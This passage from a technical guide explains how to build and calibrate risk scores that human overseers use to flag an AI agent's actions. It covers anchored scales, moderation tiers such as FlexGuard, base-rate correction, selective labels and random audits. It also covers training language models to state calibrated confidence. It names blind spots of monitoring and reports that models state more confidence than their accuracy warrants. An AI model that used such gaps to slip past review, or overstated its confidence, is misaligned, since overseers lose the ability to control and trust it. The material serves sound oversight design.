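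Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, raise the more serious objection that many of the older studies judged a scale by whether it reduced supposed errors such as generous ratings, which are poor indicators of accuracy. The researchers added definitions and examples of effective and ineffective behaviour to an ordinary rating form. In a laboratory test, people using the new form rated more accurately than a control group and about as accurately as people trained in rating. In the field, the new form distinguished better between the qualities being rated, although different managers received the two forms in different years. For job interviews, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, link anchored scales to better prediction,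 higher reliability and less bias.

On this evidence, clear definitions and examples are worth including, but the exact layout matters little. Anchors also can't make people report only what they saw. According to the National Research Council, supervisors seem to remember a general impression of an employee and use it to reconstruct specific behaviour when they have to give details on a form.

### Why unanchored ratings shift with the mix of cases

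A rater without anchors compares each case with the other cases they have seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci described this in his range-frequency theory in the 1960s. A rating depends partly on where a case lies between the mildest and the most extreme case, and partly on its rank among all of them:

judgement = w × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (share of cases below it)

The weight w is often close to one half. Suppose a reviewer sees commands that could cause between $0 and $10,000 of damage. A command that could cause $4,000 is 40% of the way up that range. If 80% of the month's commands are milder, the reviewer's judgement of it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, or 3.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. If only 20% are milder the next month, the judgement is 0.3, or 2.2. The same command would therefore be above a threshold of 3 in the first month and below it in the second.

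The theory predicts that reviewers will become stricter as an agent improves, because a middling command stands out more among harmless ones. David Levari and colleagues found this pattern in 2018 when they made threatening faces rarer in a series of pictures, and people began to call faces threatening that they had previously judged harmless. In a version with coloured dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

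Anchors help because they give the rater the same comparison cases every time. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education* recommends well-defined behaviours and specific examples because examiners otherwise tend to judge each student against the previous one. A language model that scores each case in a separate session can't make that comparison, but it may if the designer puts twenty cases into one prompt. The people whose ratings the designer uses to train or check the model are prone to this effect either way.

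### Probability words

In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from that report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range in the sentence itself.

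People placed the IPCC's probability words much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their interpretations varied widely. Access to the table of definitions helped little. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought answers closer to the definitions, though many still fell outside the intended range. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

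Such a misreading leads an overseer to set the wrong threshold. Suppose a designer uses "very likely harmful" for probabilities above 90%, and the overseer takes it to mean about 70%. The overseer expects about 30 false alarms in every 100 flags at that level, when there should be fewer than 10, and may decide against blocking those actions automatically. Severity adds to the confusion, because people tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse.

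The designer should therefore print the range beside the word wherever the word appears, not only in a legend. The ranges should also not overlap. Under the IPCC's definitions, an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". This overlap is harmless in a report, but it makes it unclear which cases a rule for "likely" events covers.

### Bands with a probability and an action

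Breast imaging has a scale that ties each band to both a probability and an action. The American College of Radiology publishes it as BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. In the fifth edition, from 2013, the main categories are:

| Category | Description | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
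| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another scan in six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

The bands are uneven: category 3 covers two percentage points, while 4C covers 45. This makes sense because the most important limit is 2%, where the action changes from waiting to taking a sample. The divisions above 2% are still useful after the biopsy because they help the doctor interpret the result. A benign result gives little reason for doubt if the finding was in category 4A, but in category 5 it suggests that the needle missed the tumour.

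Because each band has a probability, researchers can check it against actual cancer rates, which they couldn't do if the band were labelled only "probably benign". Wendie Berg and colleagues (2020) followed 43,628 American women whose scans were rated category 3 after a recall from screening, and found that 1.86% of them had cancer. That is just below the 2% limit, but it is an average, so the rate for some kinds of finding could be above the limit.

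BI-RADS also has a category 0, which radiologists use when they can't yet judge a scan. A risk score for an agent could include a similar category. Without one, a scorer that lacks information has to pick a number, and an overseer can't know whether a 3 means "moderate harm" or "I can't tell".

An action tied to a band may not suit every case in that band. A painful cyst can be certainly benign, which puts it in category 2, and still need draining, so "routine screening" isn't always the right recommendation for that category. The 2013 edition therefore lets radiologists recommend something other than the category's usual action. Tying bands to actions can also influence the rating. A radiologist who has already decided on a biopsy has a reason to report 4A instead of 3, and the category then just records that decision.

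### Deciles are not probabilities

COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, also has numbered bands, but these are ranks. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), sorts the raw scores of a comparison group and divides them into ten equal parts. A defendant with a score of 8 has a higher raw score than about 70% of that group. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

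A risk score of 8 out of 10 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of reoffending, though people can easily read it that way. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica checked a risk tool's scores from Broward County, Florida, against later records. About 20% of the people whose violence scores put them at medium or high risk (5 to 10 out of 10) were charged with a new violent crime within two years. Reading those scores as probabilities of 50% to 100% would have greatly overstated the risk.

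The average risk in the top decile is at most ten times the base rate, because the top tenth of cases can't contain more than all the harmful ones. With the running example's base rate of 1%, even a perfect scorer would put only 100 harmful actions among the 1,000 that score 10 out of 10, which is a risk of 10%.

A score's decile also depends on the comparison group. The same raw score may fall in decile 4 among prisoners and decile 7 among people on probation. An overseer who wants to limit harm therefore needs to see the rate of harm in each decile beside the score.

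Fixed bands don't depend on other cases, but they still need a defined meaning. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, grade AI models from F− to A+ on 19 safety benchmarks, with higher grades for safer behaviour. A model keeps its grade when a better model is added. However, one company gets a B+ for overall risk with an average of 73.5, but a B for cyberattacks with 73.3. When the dashboard counts only a model's worst answer to each item, scores fall by 14 to 37 points. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. These are self-reports, which may well be too favourable.

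### FlexGuard: five described tiers

In content moderation, a children's app and a forum for novelists need different thresholds. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that scores user prompts and AI answers from 0 to 100, so that each platform can set its own threshold. The scale has five tiers: benign (0–20), low (21–40), moderate (41–60), high (61–80) and extreme (81–100). Each tier has a separate description for each of seven kinds of harm. For privacy, a text that reveals only a surname or an occupation is low, one that combines a name with a workplace is high, and one that reveals a full identity number is extreme. For user prompts, the tiers also indicate how the AI should respond, from a normal answer to an answer with a warning to a refusal.

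The training data came with labels of only "safe" or "unsafe", so the researchers had to create the scores:

1. A larger language model read each text with the tier descriptions and gave it a score and a reason. The researchers chose this model because it agreed with people more often than two others did on 1,000 texts.
2. They rescaled the scores to fit the original labels. Safe texts went into the range 0–40 and unsafe ones into 40–100, so a raw score of 50 became 20 for a safe text and 70 for an unsafe one.
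3. They trained FlexGuard, which has about 8 billion parameters, to imitate the reasons and scores.
4. They trained it further with rewards. It gained or lost 1 point for the kind of harm, and received between −2 and 2 points depending on how close its score was to the target.

The second step moves some scores away from their descriptions, so a text the larger model rated "moderate" can end up as "high". Even so, agreement with people rose slightly, from 69.9% to 72.1% for prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% for answers. The points added under the rubric can also move a text into a higher tier. A text in the low tier starts at 30 points, and adding 8 for intensity, 3 for a major risk factor and 3 for its share of the text brings it to 44, which is moderate.

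The default thresholds follow the tiers. A strict platform flags scores of 20 or above, a moderate one 40 or above, and a loose one 60 or above. A text that scores exactly 20 is therefore benign according to the scale's description but flagged on a strict platform. This could affect many texts if the model tends to produce round numbers, as language models often do.

#### Results against yes-or-no moderators

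The test set has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers, half of them benign and the rest spread equally over the other four tiers. The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. For the yes-or-no moderators, the researchers used the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score and tuned a threshold for each level of strictness. These are the results for prompts:

| Moderator | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
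|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| WildGuard, tuned | 78.8% | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3, tuned | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |

FlexGuard's advantage is largest on the loose setting, where a moderator has to distinguish serious harm from mild harm. Yes-or-no training does little to teach a model that distinction. LlamaGuard 3's 66.7% is what a moderator would get by flagging every prompt. FlexGuard's lead is smaller for answers, where it averages 78.7% with the default thresholds and 80.3% with tuned ones. Qwen3Guard averages 76.6%, and GPT-5, which received written instructions instead of a threshold, averages 77.4%.

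Ding and colleagues take the drop in scores from the strict setting to the loose one as a sign that yes-or-no moderators are brittle. Part of the drop comes from the measure, which gives lower scores when fewer texts count as unsafe. Half of the texts count as unsafe on the strict setting but only a quarter on the loose one, so a moderator that caught 80% of unsafe texts and flagged 15% of safe ones on both settings would still see its score fall from 82% to 71%. This doesn't affect comparisons between moderators on the same setting. The comparison with GPT-5 is also hard to interpret because the printed instructions for the strict and moderate prompts are identical.

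Another experiment suggests that the descriptions matter more than the range of numbers. When the researchers trained the same model on random scores, low for safe texts and high for unsafe ones, its average F1 for answers was 58.5%, worse than the 64.6% from plain yes-or-no training. Training on scores based on the tier descriptions gave 75.3%, before any rescaling or rewards. Some of this gain must come from the larger model's judgement, which the random scores lacked.

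FlexGuard's scores express severity. A score of 70 doesn't mean 70% of such texts cause harm, or that a reviewer would object to 70% of them. Ding and colleagues call the scores "calibrated", but they mean the scores fit the labels and tiers. An overseer can set a threshold of 60 to block what the rubric describes as high or extreme, but can't use the scores to predict how many flags will be correct.

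### Writing and testing anchors

A designer can combine these methods into one procedure:

1. List the actions that the overseer could take, and put a limit between two bands wherever the action might change. Add a separate code for "not enough information".
2. Ask people who handle the cases to write down real examples, especially ones close to those limits.
3. Give the examples, shuffled and without labels, to a second group. Ask them to sort the examples into bands, and drop or rewrite those on which they disagree.
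4. Write each description around the surviving examples. State whether the score is a probability, a severity or a rank, print any range beside the word, and say which band a score on the limit belongs to.
5. Have raters score the same 20 test cases once among mostly harmless cases and once among mostly harmful ones. If the ratings move, the anchors are too weak.
6. Run the scorer on new cases that resemble the anchors, and check that they land in the right bands.

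The third and fifth steps require agreement between raters as well as correlation, because two reviewers can rank the commands identically and still flag different ones at the same threshold. In *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, Tinsley and Weiss (1975) distinguish reliability from agreement in this way.

In the last test, the designer gives each overseer the band descriptions, without scores or expected numbers of flags, and asks for the mildest band that a person should review. Five bands allow four cut-offs, so two overseers who guessed would agree a quarter of the time. Six overseers provide 15 pairs to compare, so agreement among them is less likely to be luck. Each overseer then decides on about 40 actual cases, again without seeing the scores.

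If two overseers choose the same band but disagree about the cases, the band descriptions are too vague. If they choose different bands but agree about the cases, they are reading the descriptions differently, and better examples near the limit should help. If they disagree about both, they may want different levels of protection. Rewriting the anchors won't settle that, so the organisation has to decide whose judgement to use when setting the threshold.

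## Calibrating the score against outcomes

Clear anchors help people agree on what a score means, but designers have to compare scores with outcomes to learn how often harm follows a given score. Medical researchers have long experience with this comparison and still often skip it. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, medical studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other measure.

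### Comparing predicted and observed harm

Suppose people label 20,000 of the agent's actions as harmful or harmless, and the designer sorts the actions by risk score. These figures are invented:

| Score | Actions | Average score | Harmful actions predicted | Harmful actions found | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 17,000 | 0.2% | 34 | 51 | 0.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 2,400 | 4% | 96 | 60 | 2.5% |
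| 10% to 50% | 500 | 25% | 125 | 50 | 10% |
| Above 50% | 100 | 80% | 80 | 39 | 39% |
| All | 20,000 | 1.7% | 335 | 200 | 1.0% |

Van Calster and colleagues describe a series of increasingly strict checks, beginning with the average level. Here the scores predict 335 harmful actions but people found 200, so the scores are too high overall. The next check is the spread. The lowest scores are too low and the highest are much too high, so the scores are too extreme, which often happens when a model is too complex for its training data. Finally, the designer plots the observed rate against the score. For a calibrated score, the curve follows the diagonal.

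Logistic regression can correct the level and the spread together. It finds the a and b that best fit the outcomes in this formula:

corrected log-odds = a + b × log-odds of the score

A calibrated score has a = 0 and a calibration slope, b, of 1. In the table, a is about −1.45 and b is about 0.7, so a score of 25% becomes about 10%, and a score of 80% becomes 38%.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts blocked heart arteries. Its developers used data from 18 European and American centres, and other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63, so when the model estimated one patient's odds at nine times another's, the true ratio was only about four. The model also overestimated risk on average, and the researchers had to re-estimate the model on the local patients.

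A method that fits only two numbers can't correct every pattern of error. Isotonic regression assumes only that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. If neighbouring groups of equal size have harm rates of 1%, 4%, 3% and 10%, it merges the middle two at 3.5% and leaves the others alone. It needs more data, and no threshold can separate the cases it merges. Neither method can separate cases that already share a score, such as the many that language models rate at exactly 95.

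Developers often calibrate the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible answers by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a divisor of 4.1 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. That divisor changes an uncorrected split of 99% to 1% between two answers into 75% to 25%. They fitted the number on 1,000 questions and used a separate 1,000 for their experiments. Using separate questions matters because any correction looks better on the cases used to fit it.

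A suggested minimum for a reliable calibration curve is 200 cases with the event and 200 without. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to check only the level and slope when there are fewer cases. At a base rate of 1%, finding 200 harmful actions requires labelling about 20,000 actions. The agent produces that many in two days, but reviewers would need far longer to label them.

### Why one summary number isn't enough

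Researchers usually summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They group cases by score, take the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. For the table above, the error is 0.8 percentage points, but it is that small only because 85% of the actions have tiny scores that are nearly right. An overseer who blocks everything above 50% would expect 80 of the 100 blocked actions to be harmful and would find 39.

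*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that this error puts only a loose limit on how much a person can lose by trusting the scores. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a measure closer to how people use thresholds. It checks ranges of scores, such as everything above a cut-off, and reports the error for the worst range, which protects against errors that cancel out across the scale. But it still gives little weight to ranges with few cases, so it too comes to about 0.8 points here.

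Which errors matter depends on the threshold. If the overseer flags everything that scores above 10%, an action that scored 80% is correctly flagged whether its true risk is 80% or 38%. Errors near 10% matter because they can change whether an action is correctly flagged. By the fitted formula, a raw score of 10% corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and the risk reaches 10% at a raw score of about 26%, so the overseer would mistakenly flag every action that scores between the two. A useful report therefore gives the predicted and observed numbers of harmful cases just above and just below each threshold under consideration, as well as the totals above it. If the base rate and how bad each kind of error is are uncertain, the designer can average performance over the plausible range of both, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recommends for medical classifiers.

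### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train and test scorers on sets in which half the cases are harmful, because harmful cases are scarce in ordinary data. The resulting scores are far too high wherever harm is rare. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for the correction, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in use) / (odds of harm in training)

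A score of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If the score comes from a set in which half the cases are harmful, the odds of harm in that set are 1. If 2% of cases in use are harmful, the odds of harm in use are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying the score's odds by the odds in use gives odds of 0.0476, which correspond to a 4.5% probability of harm.

| Score on a half-harmful set | Risk if 10% of cases are harmful | Risk if 2% are | Risk if 1% are |
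|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 16% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 67% | 50% |

If a score was fitted on data that was half harmful, a value of 0.99 means only a 50% chance of harm at the running example's base rate of 1%. Correcting for the base rate shifts every score's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. On a scale where 10 points double the odds, moving from half-harmful data to a base rate of 2% lowers every score by 56 points.

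Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained models to recognise ovarian cancer in women with tumours, using data in which about 19% of the tumours were malignant. Models trained on the original data predicted risks that were right on average. When the researchers balanced the classes first, the predicted log-odds were too high by 1.3 to 1.5, consistent with the 1.44 given by Elkan's formula. Balancing didn't improve how well the models ranked patients by risk, and at thresholds of 30% and above, using the balanced models to decide whom to treat was worse than treating nobody.

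The formula assumes that the proportion of harmful cases has changed but that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. If harmless cases look more like attacks in use than they did in training, the corrected scores will be too high. The original scores also have to be calibrated for their own base rate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that the scores of modern neural networks aren't calibrated. The designer should therefore recalibrate them before applying the correction.

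Often nobody knows the new base rate. An older algorithm that Alexandari and colleagues build on estimates it without labels. It starts from an assumed base rate, corrects all the scores to match, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) develops another way to estimate the rate after deployment. These methods are risky when harm is rare, and a small labelled sample is a safer basis for the estimate. If harmless actions start to score slightly higher for some unrelated reason, the algorithm counts the change as extra harm. With 99 harmless actions for every harmful one, even a slight change can cause an error larger than the true rate.

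### When harm is too rare to count

A labelled sample may contain no harmful cases. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. So if people find no harm in 3,000 cases, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. To lower the limit to 0.01%, they would have to label 30,000 cases and again find none.

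At threshold A, the agent's system lets 9,415 actions run each day, of which 10 (about 0.11%) are harmful. A team that checked a random 300 of these each day would find no harmful actions on almost three days out of four. On those days, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, which would still allow as many as 94 harmful actions a day.

The precision of an estimated rate depends on how many harmful cases are found, not on how many cases are labelled. Ten harmful actions among 1,000 suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the sample can't show that a score of 1% is right and 1.5% is wrong. Logistic recalibration will still produce a figure for risks of 0.01%, but that figure relies on the shape of the formula rather than on observed cases. This range also assumes that the cases are independent. If 3,000 actions come from 50 sessions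 that each repeat similar commands, they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent actions would.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The threshold often determines which outcomes become known, whereas the discussion so far assumed that people could label any case. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail. Courts learn whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that person, so there are no outcomes for evaluating a model's decision to release someone the judge detained. A similar problem in medicine is called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, patients get a definitive test only if something leads a doctor to order it, so studies of those patients can give a misleading estimate of how well a cheaper test works for everyone.

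For the agent, the way the company collects labels determines which errors stay hidden. If reviewers judge only flagged actions, the designer learns about false alarms but not misses. If the system blocks flagged actions and the company records only the damage that occurs, the designer learns about some misses but can't tell which blocked actions were false alarms. In both cases, the data depend on the decision rule that the overseer wants to evaluate. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this difficulty as the core of the problem.

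#### Reject inference in credit

Lenders have this problem with every applicant they turn down. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that tests its scoring model only on past borrowers. In that test, 1.4% of the loans the model would approve went bad, but 21% did when the model chose among new applicants.

Reject inference estimates the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues could test it properly because Monedo, an online lender, had granted some loans at random. They trained models with several methods and measured the share of bad loans among those each model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

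| Treatment of rejected applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Assume that all would default | 31.4% |
| Label them by a cut-off on the old model's score | 24.6% |
| Assign outcomes at random, using an assumed default rate for each score band | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to borrowers who resemble the wider population | 23.5% |
| Infer outcomes for a small, selected group | 22.1% |

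Most methods did about as well as ignoring the rejects, and some did worse. The researchers' own method did best. It leaves most rejects unlabelled because wrong guesses do more harm than missing data.

Missing outcomes harmed the evaluation of the models more than their training. The researchers gave each rejected applicant a random outcome, with probabilities taken from an existing score, and averaged the results over many draws. On the Monedo loans, this cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimated that a lender using this forecast to choose its approval rate, and therefore its threshold, would earn about $29 more on an average loan of $375, compared with $3 more from the better training method.

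These methods must make assumptions about people the lender never observed. Weighting fails if the lender rejects everyone below a fixed score, because then there are no borrowers like the worst applicants to give more weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. If staff also relied on facts outside the data, rejected applicants may be riskier than borrowers with the same recorded details, and the lender can't tell by how much from accepted loans alone. Finding out which methods worked required loans granted at random.

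#### Random audits on both sides

An overseer can collect the missing outcomes by auditing at random above and below the threshold. Suppose that, each day, the company picks one in five of the actions flagged at threshold A and one in fifty of the allowed ones, and reviewers judge them without seeing the scores. After 20 days, the expected results are:

| | Actions | Audited | Found harmful | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
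|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,700 | 2,340 | 360 | 5 | 1,800 |
| Allowed | 188,300 | 3,766 | 4 | 50 | 200 |

Each audited action is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so that it also represents similar actions that were not audited. The weighted totals give a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, both correct. Without the weights, the base rate would appear to be 6% and the sensitivity 99%. The designer should use the same weights when recalibrating the score.

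The estimate of misses is still rough because it comes from only four harmful actions. The true number could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 510, which puts the sensitivity between 78% and 97%. The company can get a more precise estimate with the same effort by auditing more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose that 8 of the 10 daily misses are among the 1,000 allowed actions with the highest scores. Auditing one in ten of those and one in a hundred of the rest takes about as much work as before, and reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 100 to about 75. It also finds about 16 harmful actions just below the threshold, which is where the overseer most needs evidence before lowering the threshold. *Hidden Tails* (2026) formalizes this choice by calculating the range of worst-case losses compatible with the outcomes already seen, then ranking further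 outcomes by how much each would narrow that range per unit of cost.

Every group of actions, however safe it looks, should have some chance of being selected for review, because weighting can't make up for cases that nobody ever checks. Reviewers can inspect allowed actions afterwards at no risk, but blocked actions are harder to check because they never ran. A lender can grant loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject and accept the losses, but nobody should let an agent delete a live database to see whether the block was justified. Reviewers can judge such actions without running them, or run them on a copy of the system. The resulting labels are reviewers' expectations, which the designer should compare with real damage among the allowed actions. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts consistently make the same decision, the designer can treat their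 shared judgement as the outcome.

### How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Many scorers are language models that simply write down a number. When GPT-5.2 put its confidence at 95 out of 100, it was right 85% of the time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a study in which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, and another in which leading models gave false information in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks while expressing high confidence. It attributes much of the problem to tests and training that mark answers only as right or wrong, so that guessing can score higher than answering "I don't know".

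More accurate models aren't reliably better calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no positive relationship between accuracy and calibration among several leading models, and trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to match them. However, its comparison measured only discrimination, or how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so an overseer would still have to recalibrate the model's scores.

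#### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misjudged confidence and called the result RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 or 0:

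reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 100% earns 0.20 on average, and one that states 60% earns 0.36, the highest possible average for that answer. In general, a model that states the true probability p earns p² on average, so it can also earn more by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Logarithmic penalties, another common choice, can favour such answers even when correct answers are also rewarded. With a logarithmic penalty, the 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average, less than the zero earned by an answer that is certainly wrong and labelled as such.

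Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points.

| Training | HotpotQA | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 53 | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37 | 46 |
| The same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 7 | 24 |
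| RLCR | 3 | 21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was almost as accurate as the right-or-wrong reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%). But the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 3 points on HotpotQA, the task it was trained on, to 21 points on other tasks. An overseer who had checked a threshold of 80% confidence on HotpotQA would have no reason to expect it to give 80% accuracy on those tasks. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration on new tasks worse than in the base model, so RLCR is the better starting point, but each new task still needs its own labelled cases to check the threshold. On new tasks, the RLCR model also sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

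The improvement came mainly from the reward and much less from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the ordinarily trained model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model without that analysis had an error of 9 points.

#### Telling the model how confident it must be

An overseer can also put the threshold in the instructions. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating in each test the confidence a model must have before it answers, so that declining to answer is the best choice below that level. The paper uses the term "behavioural calibration" for answering and abstaining in the right cases, which doesn't require the model to report a number.

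Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models follow such instructions without special training. They told four models to answer only above a given confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the required confidence rose, but not in line with its own confidence. On questions where its calibrated token probabilities put its confidence at 80%, it abstained half the time when the required confidence was only about 46%. An overseer who wrote "46%" would in effect have set a threshold of 80%, and GPT-4o would have shifted gradually from answering to abstaining around it.

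The relationship also differed between models. A one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in required confidence in GPT-4o, but only a 0.66-point rise in Google's Gemma 3. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. An overseer who puts a percentage in a prompt therefore has to measure its effect for each model and each wording.

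*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow a required confidence level, p. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) points. At 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average and is worth giving. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same answer loses 1 point on average and the model does better to abstain.

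An earlier attempt with this reward failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the required percentage. He and his colleagues traced the failure to the training algorithm, which generates several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half wrong, the rewards are 1 and −3 at a requirement of 75%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the difference between the penalties is lost. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high requirements, which otherwise made training unstable.

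Their method worked in part. As the required confidence rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller of their two models raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the average accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it responded even to one-point changes in the required confidence. A comparison model trained with RLCR reported its confidence only in steps of ten points, so adjusting a threshold within the gap between two steps would have had no effect.

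The researchers trained the larger model on mathematics and HotpotQA, and the method failed to transfer to other kinds of questions. They measured how far the model's accuracy fell short of the required level, averaged over requirements from 0% to 90%. The shortfall was at most 0.3 points on the three mathematics tests and 0.9 on HotpotQA, but 7 points on graduate-level science questions, 21 on AA-Omniscience, a broad test of knowledge, and 37 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. A model that got only 9% of its answers right at every requirement, including 90%, would have a shortfall of about 37 points. He and colleagues attribute errors on such questions mostly to missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for telling good answers from bad ones.

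Abstaining also creates selective labels, since nobody sees the answers the model withholds. The overseer can recover these answers by setting the required confidence to zero on a random sample of questions, and can check them before anyone relies on them. If most of the answers the model would normally withhold turn out to be right, the requirement is stricter in practice than its stated value.

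## Deriving a threshold from costs and review capacity

With a calibrated score, an overseer can derive a threshold from how bad a false alarm is and how bad a miss is. Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful. Allowing it costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The two are equal at the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

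Above this probability, flagging the action does less harm on average than allowing it. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the break-even probability is 1/51, or about 2%. Only this ratio matters, so the overseer just needs to say how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss. Medical researchers often trace the idea to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should test or treat.

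The same formula gives the ratio of costs implied by any threshold on a calibrated score. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An overseer who leaves a threshold at 50% treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

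### When every flag costs a review

The formula charges nothing for a correct flag. But if a person checks every flagged action, a harmful one takes up their time too. Flagging then costs one review whatever the risk, and the break-even probability becomes:

break-even probability = cost of a review / cost of a miss

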